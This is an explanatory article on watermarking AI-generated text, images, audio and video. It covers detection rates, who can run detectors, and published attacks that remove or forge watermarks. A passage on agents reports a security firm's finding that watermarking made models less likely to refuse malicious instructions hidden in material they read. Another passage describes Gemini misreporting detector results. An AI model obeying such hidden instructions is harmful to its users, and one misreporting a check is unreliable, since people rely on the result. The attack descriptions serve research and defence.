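The other large companies acted after the EU began requiring machine-readable marks on AI text in August 2026. Because the rule applies to every rival, it removes some of the commercial reason for not watermarking. On 14 August Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. It has since added the watermark to many older models, and its list of supported models now has 19 entries, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark is in text from Anthropic's own apps, its coding tool and the interface that other companies use to build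 on Claude, and in text from supported models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide and says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned this claim. He argued that Anthropic could in principle switch the watermark on for EU users alone, because it acts only while the model is writing and needs no retraining. A reader pointed out that text written elsewhere may still end up in the EU.

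OpenAI, by contrast, turns on its watermark, textGrain, by default only for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. It announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. Companies anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for selected models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

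textGrain is live, though the extent of its use in the EU is less clear. Business customers could turn it on from the day of the announcement. OpenAI said that eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex would get it over the following weeks, and in November the proofreading company Vappingo, in *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* (2026), still described that rollout as under way. The deadline for bringing older systems into line with the EU rules was 2 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. OpenAI's announcement did not spell out which ChatGPT and Codex text is eligible.

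### What OpenAI's tests found

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the test results that OpenAI published with its announcement. OpenAI set the detector to aim for a false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, it found the watermark only 17% of the time.

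OpenAI also said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison. Anthropic's two explanations of Claude's watermark include no detection rates. Mistral's figure of 91% to 95% comes from its own tests at a stricter false positive rate. Mistral and OpenAI tested different texts, so their results can't be used to tell whether Mistral's method is better.

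For an unedited 200-token passage of the kind OpenAI tested, finding textGrain multiplies the odds that an OpenAI model was involved by about 80, and not finding it divides them by about five. If someone has changed a quarter of the words, finding the mark still multiplies the odds by 17, but not finding it lowers them by only 16%, so a negative result is then weak evidence that no OpenAI model was involved.

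A false positive rate of 1% is also high for a university, because it would wrongly flag about 200 of every 20,000 honest essays. The university could use a stricter threshold, but it would miss more AI text. In the green-list example, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 requires a z of 4.26, so the unedited passage, with a z of 3.5, would no longer be flagged.

Watermarks don't clearly beat style detectors at catching careless users. In Epoch AI's test, the style detector Pangram made no errors on human passages or basic-prompt AI passages, though those passages were longer, about 500 words. But a watermark's calculated error rate shouldn't depend on whether the writer is a novelist or someone using a second language. A watermark also points to a particular provider, and it still works when the next model writes in a less recognisable style.

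### Who can run a check

Most readers can't test a text for any of the major watermarks.

| Provider | Text that carries the watermark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and website | Not the public: Google's public check covers images, video and audio |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional for business customers elsewhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

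Anthropic's preview is open to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, all of which have to apply. It is also open to some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI decides on applications case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds the watermark, not who the user was or what they asked. OpenAI says it is keeping the tool off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives.

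Security is another reason to restrict access, because an open detector would help people remove or forge the watermark, in text as in images. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, describes how tightly AI companies control their detectors and keys. Google's watermarking code is open and OpenAI plans to release its own, but the code can't find the watermark in Gemini's or ChatGPT's text without the company's key or a detector trained to recognise that watermark.

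Even an approved fact-checker needs more than one detector, because Claude's detector can't identify ChatGPT's watermark. The two companies use different keys and methods. Using several detectors also raises the chance of a false positive. If five detectors each had a false positive rate of 1%, at least one of them would flag about 5% of human texts.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

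Anthropic's announcement angered some people who care about prose. Gruber called the watermark "a perversion of writing" and wrote that it was unacceptable for a tool "to sacrifice an iota of clarity" to hide clues about where a text came from. Readers replied that models already choose their words partly at random. In a follow-up, Gruber said he knew this, but that ordinary randomness is meant to improve the output. Keyvan (2026) describes in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* how the argument then turned to how to define or measure quality.

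Whether Gruber is right depends on the method. A green list does override the model's usual word choices. If the model gives a red word a 70% chance and a green word 30%, and the software raises the raw score of green words by 2, the model will write the green word about three-quarters of the time. Sometimes the two words will be equally good, but over a long text the model will probably use some slightly worse ones.

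The objection is much weaker against a method that preserves the probabilities. With Aaronson's rule, or a tournament of two-candidate matches, the watermark is as likely to improve a word choice as to worsen it. Anthropic says that its version changes only the source of the randomness and never pushes Claude toward a word such as "nubilous" that it wouldn't otherwise have considered. An objection to software choosing words at random would apply to language models in general.

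The available measurements agree with the theory. In Google's trial on Gemini, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. In a separate study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same result from its internal tests. Thumbs-up ratings are crude and might not reflect a small loss of rhythm or precision, but a loss that millions of users failed to notice can't be very large.

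*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a slightly different defence from Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters and the major providers had settled on a threshold of 200 tokens. In a short text, a provider would have to bias the word choices more strongly to leave a detectable mark. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector still missed one psychology passage in five.

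Watermarking's effect on AI agents is a more serious concern than its effect on prose style, because changing a word in an agent's output can change what the agent does. In *The Provenance Tax*, Lasso Security tested SynthID-Text on six models. The watermark changed whether models called software tools correctly and made them less likely to refuse malicious instructions hidden in material they read. On some models, it changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did.

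Lasso Security sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in such risks. Some of the changes are also expected, since a new set of random numbers will always change some answers, for better or worse. But weaker refusals are harmful, and a method that preserves probabilities could still cause them in particular cases. The guarantee holds on average over many possible keys, while a company may use one key for a long time. If that key steers a certain prompt toward a bad action, it may do so every time someone uses the prompt. These results don't show that Claude has the problem, but they are a good reason to test watermarked agents separately from watermarked prose.

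### Written by AI or edited by AI

A watermark shows that a model chose some of the words, but not whose ideas they express. Anthropic says that a detector cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a human essay, it should leave little trace of a watermark, because nearly all the words remain the writer's. The corrections may be too few for a detector to notice. Asking for a more academic style is more likely to leave a detectable watermark, because Claude may replace whole sentences. Axios points out that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own releases just by having Claude clean them up.

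Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, suggests that the strength of the mark could indicate how much Claude was used, as well as whether it was, but this works only for text that nobody has changed since. In the green-list example, an AI-written passage fell to a z of about 2.0 after a person replaced a quarter of its words. A passage in which a person wrote 44% of the words and an AI wrote the rest in one unbroken stretch would also score about 2.0, so the score can't be used to distinguish a lightly disguised AI text from a genuine collaboration.

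A watermark is weakest as proof of cheating when the text is a translation. A student might research and write an essay in Turkish, then ask Claude to translate it into English. Claude would choose every English word, so the translation would carry as strong a watermark as an essay Claude wrote from a one-line prompt.

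## How are AI images, audio and video watermarked?

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 786,000 colour values, and software can change most of them slightly without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI and several other companies have adopted, usually survives compression, cropping and screenshots. Anyone can now check a file for it, but each checking tool recognises only certain companies' marks, so a picture may still come from an AI even if a tool finds no mark.

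### Marking a finished image

Google adds its watermark after the AI model has finished the image (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). A neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to the image. A second network, the decoder, later looks for the pattern without needing the original image.

Developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks an image, other software damages it at random, for instance by compressing or rotating it, and the decoder has to tell marked images from unmarked ones. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

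ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

where x is an image, f is the encoder, τ is a random edit and g is the decoder, which should answer +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one. The penalty ℓ is large when the answer is wrong. There is one constraint: the visible difference between x and f(x) must stay below a set limit. Nobody designs the pattern by hand. The encoder learns to hide it in whatever features of the image tend to survive the edits.

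A trained decoder's false positive rate, unlike a text watermark's, cannot be calculated in advance, so Gowal and colleagues measure it by running the decoder on a large set of images they know to be unmarked. They set the threshold so that very few of these images score above it. The resulting rate holds for similar images, but an unusual kind of photograph could trigger the decoder more often.

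### Marking the noise an image starts from

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and remove the noise step by step until a picture appears. A developer can put a watermark in the starting noise. The standard example is Tree-Ring, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Any grid of numbers, including the random noise from which a diffusion model makes a picture, can be written as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Tree-Ring's software lists the strengths of the noise's waves in a second grid, with the widest waves at the centre, and overwrites the central area with concentric rings, each with a single value. It then converts this grid back into noise, and the model makes a picture from it as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then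 looks for the rings in its grid of wave strengths. Rotating a picture also rotates this grid, but a ring looks the same after a rotation, so the mark remains.

This kind of watermark affects which picture the model makes, so there is no unmarked original for it to degrade. Some of these methods preserve image quality perfectly, though they may make a model's pictures less varied.

Gowal and colleagues chose to mark finished images mainly for practical reasons. A mark in the noise is tied to a particular model, so Google would need a different detector for each model and version, whereas a single encoder can mark finished images from all of them. Detecting a mark in the noise also requires running the diffusion model backwards, which is slow. Detection speed matters because they expect platforms and search engines to eventually check most of the pictures on the web, so detectors would run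 far more often than encoders.

### Visibility, capacity and durability

The simplest watermark carries one bit, which shows only whether the mark is present. A longer message, called the payload, can record which model or which company's customer made the picture. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 image. Other published methods carry between 32 and 256 bits.

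Longer payloads are harder to read back in full. After ordinary edits, SynthID's decoder read 99.59% of individual bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly in about 57% of images. The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged images, but designers still need to use some of the bits for redundancy. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, which is one reason Gowal and colleagues think watermarks that anyone can verify will need larger payloads.

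A stronger pattern would carry more bits and survive more damage, but people might see it. Google compared methods by having people look for flaws in either the marked or the unmarked version of a picture, and it collected 10,000 ratings per method. StegaStamp, an older method that withstands noise and compression almost perfectly, added the most visible flaws, and SynthID added the fewest.

Logos, pixel art, black-and-white photographs and smooth gradients are hard to watermark because they have few places to hide a pattern. Gowal and colleagues say a company may choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A missing watermark is therefore less informative for a plain logo than for a street scene.

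### Sound and video

For audio, SynthID converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is at each moment. It adds the mark there and converts the result back into sound, according to Glitchwire, a small technology site. Google designed the mark to survive being played through speakers. Length matters, as it does in text. OpenAI warns that its tool may miss the mark in a very short or heavily modified clip.

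A video is a series of images, so an encoder can mark its frames. It can mark early frames while the model is still generating later ones, whereas a single image has to be finished first. Because individual frames carry the mark, a screenshot may be enough to check a video. Gowal and colleagues leave to future work how to handle audio and video files that are only partly AI-made, such as a real interview with one synthetic sentence.

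### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Google tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday edits, including compression, filters, rotation and added text. The table compares SynthID with StegaStamp, Meta's WAM and Video Seal, Adobe's TrustMark and Microsoft's InvisMark. Google set every detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Payload in bits | Marks found, all edits | Marks found, rotation and other changes of geometry | Marks found, several edits combined at full strength |
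|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 136 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 98% |
| WAM | 32 | 91% | 84% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 89% | 68% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 79% | 41% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72% | 25% | 27% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70% | 61% | 7% |

Google chose the edits and had developed SynthID to withstand them, which may explain part of SynthID's lead. But even a much smaller lead would be impressive, since SynthID also had the fewest visible flaws.

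Journalists have mostly found the same. Ars Technica concluded in 2026 that *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*, and a French article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the mark as particularly resistant to edits and compression. In July 2026 a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms through screenshots, and the mark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Such stories are a biased sample, though, because a fake that has lost its mark doesn't make news as a successful detection.

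A well-made watermark can survive a screenshot. To simulate a screenshot that has passed through social media, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shrinks the image to 75% of its size, compresses it and enlarges it again. These changes leave everything in the picture recognisable, and a good encoder hides its pattern in features that survive them. Photographing a screen does more damage because it adds glare, a tilted angle and the camera's own processing. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification site of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's tool failed to detect the watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

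Other companies' marks may be more fragile. EBU Spotlight cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

Editing a marked picture with another company's AI is a bigger risk to the watermark than any of these. The second model may rebuild the whole image instead of changing one part, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding can remove a watermark. They made SynthID withstand some weak rebuilding models, but the 30 everyday edits did not include rebuilding. If the second company marks its output, a check would still show that AI was involved, but not where the picture came from. People can also rebuild an image on purpose to remove the mark.

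### How widely companies use SynthID

Google launched its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023. It had marked more than 20 billion items by November 2025, according to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). By May 2026 the total was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. By October it had reached 180 billion images and videos (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026), an increase of more than half a billion a day since May. These are Google's own counts, and they don't show what share of all AI pictures carries a mark.

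Since February 2025, Google Photos has also applied the mark to real photographs that people alter with Reimagine, a generative editing feature. Very small changes, such as recolouring a flower in the background, may leave no detectable mark, according to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025).

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API for developers, and extended it to audio on 31 July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the mark as a backup for files that have lost their signed metadata. Nvidia, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses another.

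Most viewers will see no sign of these watermarks. Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible watermark from AI content, though the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). OpenAI puts a visible notice on an image if the user asks for one. Viewers who want to know whether something is AI-made therefore have to run a check, and few do. According to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*, people had used Google's verification tools 50 million times by May 2026, which works out to about one check for every 2,000 marked images and videos.

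### How to check a file

The SynthID Detector website, which Google opened to everyone on 7 October 2026, is the best place to start because it covers the most companies. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). They then upload the file, ideally the earliest copy they can find.

| Tool | Files | Whose marks it recognises |
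|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector website | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
| Gemini, Google Search and Chrome | Images, video, audio | Google |
| OpenAI Verify | Images, audio | OpenAI |
| Meta's detector | Images, video, audio | Meta |
| TikTok's detector | Images, video | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools |

Simons's list of companies for Google's website does not include ElevenLabs, so someone who suspects a cloned voice may need to check elsewhere.

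These gaps have two causes. A decoder can read only the kind of pattern it learned in training, so Google's decoder can't read Meta's Content Seal, and Claude's text detector can't read ChatGPT's watermark. But Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for images, and Google's website recognises both companies' marks, while Gemini and OpenAI Verify each report only their own company's. This second limit seems to be a choice about what each tool reports, since the payload in a shared watermark can identify which company used it.

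Meta could solve the first problem by sharing its decoder, but that would carry the security risks of any open detector. Companies could instead run checking services that other tools consult. That would keep the decoders private and let a single website check for every company's mark.

### What the answer means

If OpenAI Verify finds a mark, the file came from OpenAI's tools or passed through them. OpenAI cautions that a mark doesn't show who made the content, whether it is accurate, or whether it is in its proper context. Fact-checkers often need to know only whether the file came from such tools. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) cites OpenAI's SynthID mark as showing that a supposed photo of the British home secretary was AI-generated.

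In Google's tests, detecting a mark would multiply by about 1,000 the odds that the image was marked. Results have been less clear in actual use, as with the politicians' disputed images that Full Fact investigated. Google has said its detector website can highlight the parts of an image that carry the mark, which helps distinguish a fully generated image from a real photograph edited in one corner.

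Checking for a watermark through Gemini adds another source of error because the chatbot can misreport the detector's result. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked it about a picture of someone crying that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first said that the picture contained Google's mark, but in a third test it said that Google's AI had not made the picture. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) found a more regular fault. When he uploaded a second file to the same chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first, so it called a real photo AI-made and failed to flag an AI image. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed this. A dedicated checking website is safer than a chatbot because it has no earlier conversation that could affect the answer.

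When OpenAI Verify finds nothing, the result is inconclusive. The file may predate the watermark, come from a product that doesn't add one, or have lost its watermark in editing. It may also come from another company or from an open-weight model with no watermark.

A missing watermark is strong evidence that a recent, lightly altered picture did not come from Gemini. It is much weaker evidence that no AI made the picture, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 posts.

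## Can watermarks be removed or forged?

A determined attacker can probably remove any watermark now in use, and researchers have forged several kinds. In tests, ordinary paraphrasing software removed Google's text watermark from more than 90% of passages. Removing a watermark from an image takes more effort, and Google denies that a tool publicised in April 2026 can reliably remove its SynthID watermark from images. Text watermarks are harder to forge than to remove, but forgery may do more harm because finding a watermark is normally much stronger evidence than not finding one.

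### Why no watermark can survive every attack

Google tested SynthID against everyday edits such as compression and cropping, but someone trying to remove a watermark can do much more. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an attacker can erase any watermark if two assumptions hold, even when the provider keeps the key and the detector secret.

The theorem concerns strong watermarks, meaning ones that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without making the output much worse. It doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes.

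The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original prompt. This is often realistic, because judging an essay is no harder than writing one and the attacker can ask a language model to do it. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes, such as replacing a phrase, that preserve quality reasonably often. This assumption also requires that a long series of these changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

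The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the response is still at least as good as the original, and repeats. Each step removes very little of the watermark, but after enough steps the text no longer depends on where the attacker started, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on its original order. Only the starting text connected the attacker to the provider's key, so the detector will flag the final text about as often as it flags text written without the key. If the false positive rate is 1%, that is about 1% of the time.

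The final text can differ in meaning from the first. A student who wants to cheat needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. This gives the attacker more freedom than paraphrasing, which has to preserve the meaning. Someone who needs particular content, such as a fake letter making a specific accusation, has fewer acceptable versions to move between.

The attack fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to an equation, but the provider can't watermark that answer either.

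Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against three text watermarks, using news articles that Meta's Llama 2 model had completed. They then had GPT-4 compare the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to 1 (strong preference for the attacked text).

| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
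| Green list that depends on earlier tokens | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Green list that never changes | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| A relative of Aaronson's method | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three average z-scores fell below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, even for the watermark with a fixed green list, which best survives scattered edits. GPT-4's preference scores favored the original texts only slightly, but they cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they may understate how much it reduces quality. The same approach removed two image watermarks with little loss of quality.

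The theorem guarantees an "efficient" attack, but removing the watermark from a particular text could still take a long time. In computer science, "efficient" describes how the running time grows with the size of the problem. The attacker also has to judge the text's quality after every change, and the proof assumes that these judgements are always right. Real judgements are sometimes wrong, and the errors can add up over many changes. Zhang and colleagues say that other attacks may be more efficient than theirs against a particular watermark.

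Zhang and colleagues expect better AI to help attackers more than defenders, because better models are better judges of quality. They imagine asking a very capable model for an essay that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition that only one good essay satisfies. The model would have no choices left in which to put a watermark. Models couldn't follow such instructions in 2023, and they offered the idea only as a thought experiment.

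### Removing marks from images

*UnMarker* (2024), by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada, presents a practical attack on image watermarks. The attack works without the key, the detector or any knowledge of which watermark the image carries. According to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, a mark that is invisible but survives cropping and shrinking has to lie in the coarse and fine patterns of brightness across the picture. UnMarker disturbs those patterns where people are least likely to notice.

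Kassis and Hengartner attacked seven published watermarks. United Nations University reports that even the most resistant one was detectable in only 43% of images afterwards, and that detection of SynthID fell from 100% to about 21%. The University of Waterloo says only that the method worked more than half the time on different AI models, including Google's.

A watermark detector that misses most attacked images can still be useful if it rarely flags real photographs. If SynthID's detector kept the 0.1% false positive rate from Google's tests, finding a mark would multiply the odds that an image was originally watermarked by 210, even when the detector found the mark in only 21% of attacked images. Not finding one would lower those odds by only about a fifth. United Nations University is mistaken to call a detection rate below 50% "essentially worthless" on the grounds that it is no better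 than chance, because a coin toss would also flag half of all real photographs.

Researchers disagree about how much the UnMarker attack damages a picture and how long it takes. Kassis says the results look identical to the originals and take at most two minutes each on a powerful graphics processor. *DeMark* (2026), which presents a competing attack, says UnMarker noticeably lowers quality and can take up to five minutes.

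Some of UnMarker's success also comes from cropping. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared it with general-purpose image models on Tree-Ring, the watermark that puts rings in a picture's starting noise. Without cropping, one of these models removed the mark more effectively than UnMarker. When UnMarker also cropped 10% of the image, it left a detectable mark in 18% of pictures, compared with 56% for the general-purpose model. So an attacker may not need specialised software, though these tests used only 100 prompts and don't show how well SynthID would resist removal.

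In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark from 200 Gemini images, and to be able to strip it from AI pictures or insert it into others. According to Weatherbed, in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Google replied, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." The developer conceded that he had only confused the detector without entirely deleting the mark.

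That concession matters little to a reader who runs a check, because the result is the same whether the mark is gone or unreadable. But Weatherbed had not tested the tool, the developer's own examples don't establish how often it works, and the claim remains disputed. Google's quoted reply addresses only removal, not the alleged ability to insert the mark.

Researchers are working on image watermarks that resist such attacks. To withstand UnMarker, *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (November 2026) proposes combining two kinds of mark, one that is part of the picture's content and one that isn't. An attacker would have to defeat both, but Zhang and colleagues' theorem also applies to the combination.

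### Removing marks from text

In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich tested how easily paraphrasing removes Google's text watermark. They used Google's published method to mark texts of about 1,000 tokens from Llama 2, then ran them through standard paraphrasing software. More than 90% of attempts produced a good paraphrase in which the detector no longer found the mark. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

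Attackers who first studied a large sample of watermarked text to learn its patterns succeeded nearly 100% of the time. But most people who want to hide their use of a chatbot would not need that step. In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain lost most of its detectability under much simpler editing.

In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best paraphrasing attack on SynthID-Text succeeded in only 14% of samples, which seems to contradict the ETH result. However, an attack counted as successful only if the text's average score fell below 0.5. Watermarked texts averaged 0.563 and unwatermarked ones 0.501, so roughly half of unwatermarked texts would probably have counted as watermarked.

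Working detectors use a higher threshold than *Vaporizer* does. In *MarkSec* (2026), which compares attacks on text watermarks, the threshold for SynthID-Text was between 0.510 and 0.523 at a false positive rate of 1%. A paraphrase that scored 0.505 would pass as unmarked in *MarkSec* but count as a failed attack in *Vaporizer*. *MarkSec*'s strongest attack on SynthID-Text succeeded between 50% and 88% of the time, depending on the test and how much loss of quality it allowed. That is below the ETH figure, but still high enough that a missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

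Omidi, Dong and Wang found a different weakness in SynthID-Text, which they describe in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The simplest SynthID-Text detector averages the 0s and 1s assigned to the chosen words across all the tournament's rounds. Omidi and colleagues proved that this average becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. They designed an attack that exploits this and, by their account, completely breaks the watermark.

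Extra rounds can weaken the average because the early rounds may leave only one candidate word. Later rounds then have no effect on the choice, so the word's digits in those rounds are as random as in unmarked text. If the first 30 rounds contained all the evidence, for example, 90 more would add only noise and halve the z-score, because the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

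The proof concerns the plain average. Google's paper also describes a weighted average and a trained detector, so the result doesn't show that the watermark in Gemini or Claude fails in this way.

### Forging marks

An attacker can forge some image watermarks after seeing one marked picture. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024; CVPR 2025) describes such attacks on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Gaussian Shading is similar to Tree-Ring but can also record which customer asked for the picture.

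Müller and colleagues copied the watermark from an AI picture into real photographs and generated new pictures that carried it. They could do this using an unrelated model, without access to the one that made the original picture. In their illustration, a customer, Alice, shares an AI picture of a diving cat, and an attacker copies its watermark into a photograph of the moon landing. The provider's detector then identifies the photograph as an AI picture made by Alice. Adjusting the detection threshold did not prevent the attacks.

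Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, did the same to watermarks that software adds to a finished image. They trained a model on artificial images, without any real watermarks, to judge whether a picture looks watermarked. With this model and a single marked picture, they could both remove and forge watermarks without knowing how the watermarking method worked. SynthID also marks finished images, but success against other methods of this type doesn't prove that the attack would work on SynthID.

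Text watermarks are harder to forge, because an attacker has to learn how the key affects word choice in many different contexts. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 watermarked responses and tried to write new text that carried the mark. They counted an attempt as a success only if the text was of good quality and fooled the detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Success at forging | Success at removal with a standard paraphraser |
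|---|---|---|
| Two older green-list watermarks | More than 80% | 2% and 26% |
| SynthID-Text | 4% | More than 90% |

The contrast comes partly from how many earlier tokens determine the random numbers. SynthID-Text uses four. As with green lists, a longer context makes the mark harder to learn but easier to disturb, so Google's design protects better against forgery than against removal. Anthropic uses a version of the same method for Claude and may have made a similar trade-off.

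Forgery succeeded 15% of the time with 90,000 responses instead of 30,000. Google's trained detector cut that to 5%, because it also checks for traces of the particular language model, and the forger used a different one. Jovanović and colleagues could usually tell long forged texts from genuinely watermarked ones by statistical clues left by the forger's learning process.

These figures may understate what a better attack can do. Jovanović and colleagues asked whether a watermark could be forged through distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's output, and *DITTO* (2025) found that it can. The second model learned the watermark so well that a SynthID-Text detector recognised its writing about as reliably as the original model's, and strengthening the forgery did not clearly reduce the quality of the text. It is uncertain whether the statistical clues would also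 expose this kind of forgery.

### Why forgery may do more harm

Removing watermarks mainly makes a missing mark weaker evidence, and a careful reader wouldn't conclude much from a missing mark anyway. People do, however, have good reason to trust a mark that is found.

Google's tests imply that finding the SynthID mark on an image multiplies the odds that it was AI-made by about 1,000. If forgers put the mark on just one real photograph in 100, that figure would fall to about 90. They would pick photographs that somebody wants to discredit, such as evidence of a massacre or a politician taking a bribe, and the mark could become almost useless for judging those.

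NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that the detector Hive gave a 96.9% probability that a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café was AI-generated. Social media users then presented the result as proof that he was dead. Hive judges how content looks and does not need a watermark. Someone had apparently blurred the video's background slightly, which may have caused the error. An attacker could forge a watermark to produce a false verdict deliberately, and that verdict would seem more authoritative because watermark detectors rarely make accidental mistakes.

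An attacker could also forge a watermark to frame a writer. They could circulate a version of a journalist's article that carries a chatbot's watermark, then accuse the journalist of not having written it. Because a text watermark lies in the choice of words, the attacker would have to change some of them, and the journalist could produce the original. A photographer would find the accusation harder to disprove, since a forged image watermark leaves the picture looking the same. The original camera file would help, if the photographer still has it.

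An attacker may not need to break the watermark to make a real picture look fake. Running the picture through an AI editing tool can give it a genuine mark, as with the trivially edited photograph that Young and colleagues describe. Reporters therefore need other evidence before they call a picture fake. When The Intercept reported that the White House had posted a doctored picture of a woman crying during her arrest, it had both the result from Google's detector and the account of the woman's lawyer, who had been there and said that she was not crying.

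### Should everyone have the detector?

A watermark helps people only if they can check for it, but attackers can use a public detector to test whether they have removed or forged one. Google first tested its watermark-checking website with journalists and media professionals, as Kohli and Richardson describe, and later let everyone use it for images, video and audio.

The attacks by Kassis and Hengartner, Müller and colleagues, and Souček and colleagues all work without access to the provider's detector, so keeping it private would not stop them, but it would leave attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. If UnMarker leaves a readable SynthID mark in 21% of pictures, an attacker with a detector can find those pictures and not post them. A forger whose attempts succeed 15% of the time needs about seven attempts on average to get a convincing fake, but without a detector has no sure way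 to know which one worked.

A detector that gives an exact score helps attackers see whether each small change brings them closer to removing or forging the watermark. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Google's checks gave only a yes-or-no result, with no level of confidence. This gives attackers less information, but it also keeps honest users from seeing whether a result was borderline. Requiring people to sign in, as Google does, could let a provider notice someone who uploads hundreds of versions of the same picture.

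Making the image detector public seems right, since people can already remove image watermarks without it and fact-checkers use it to expose fakes. The case for a public text detector is weaker. Forging SynthID-Text is still fairly difficult, and a public detector would make it easier. Users might also wrongly accuse people based on a single result. But if access is restricted, a student whose university accuses them because of a watermark may be unable to repeat the test.

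### Watermarks that anyone can check and nobody can forge

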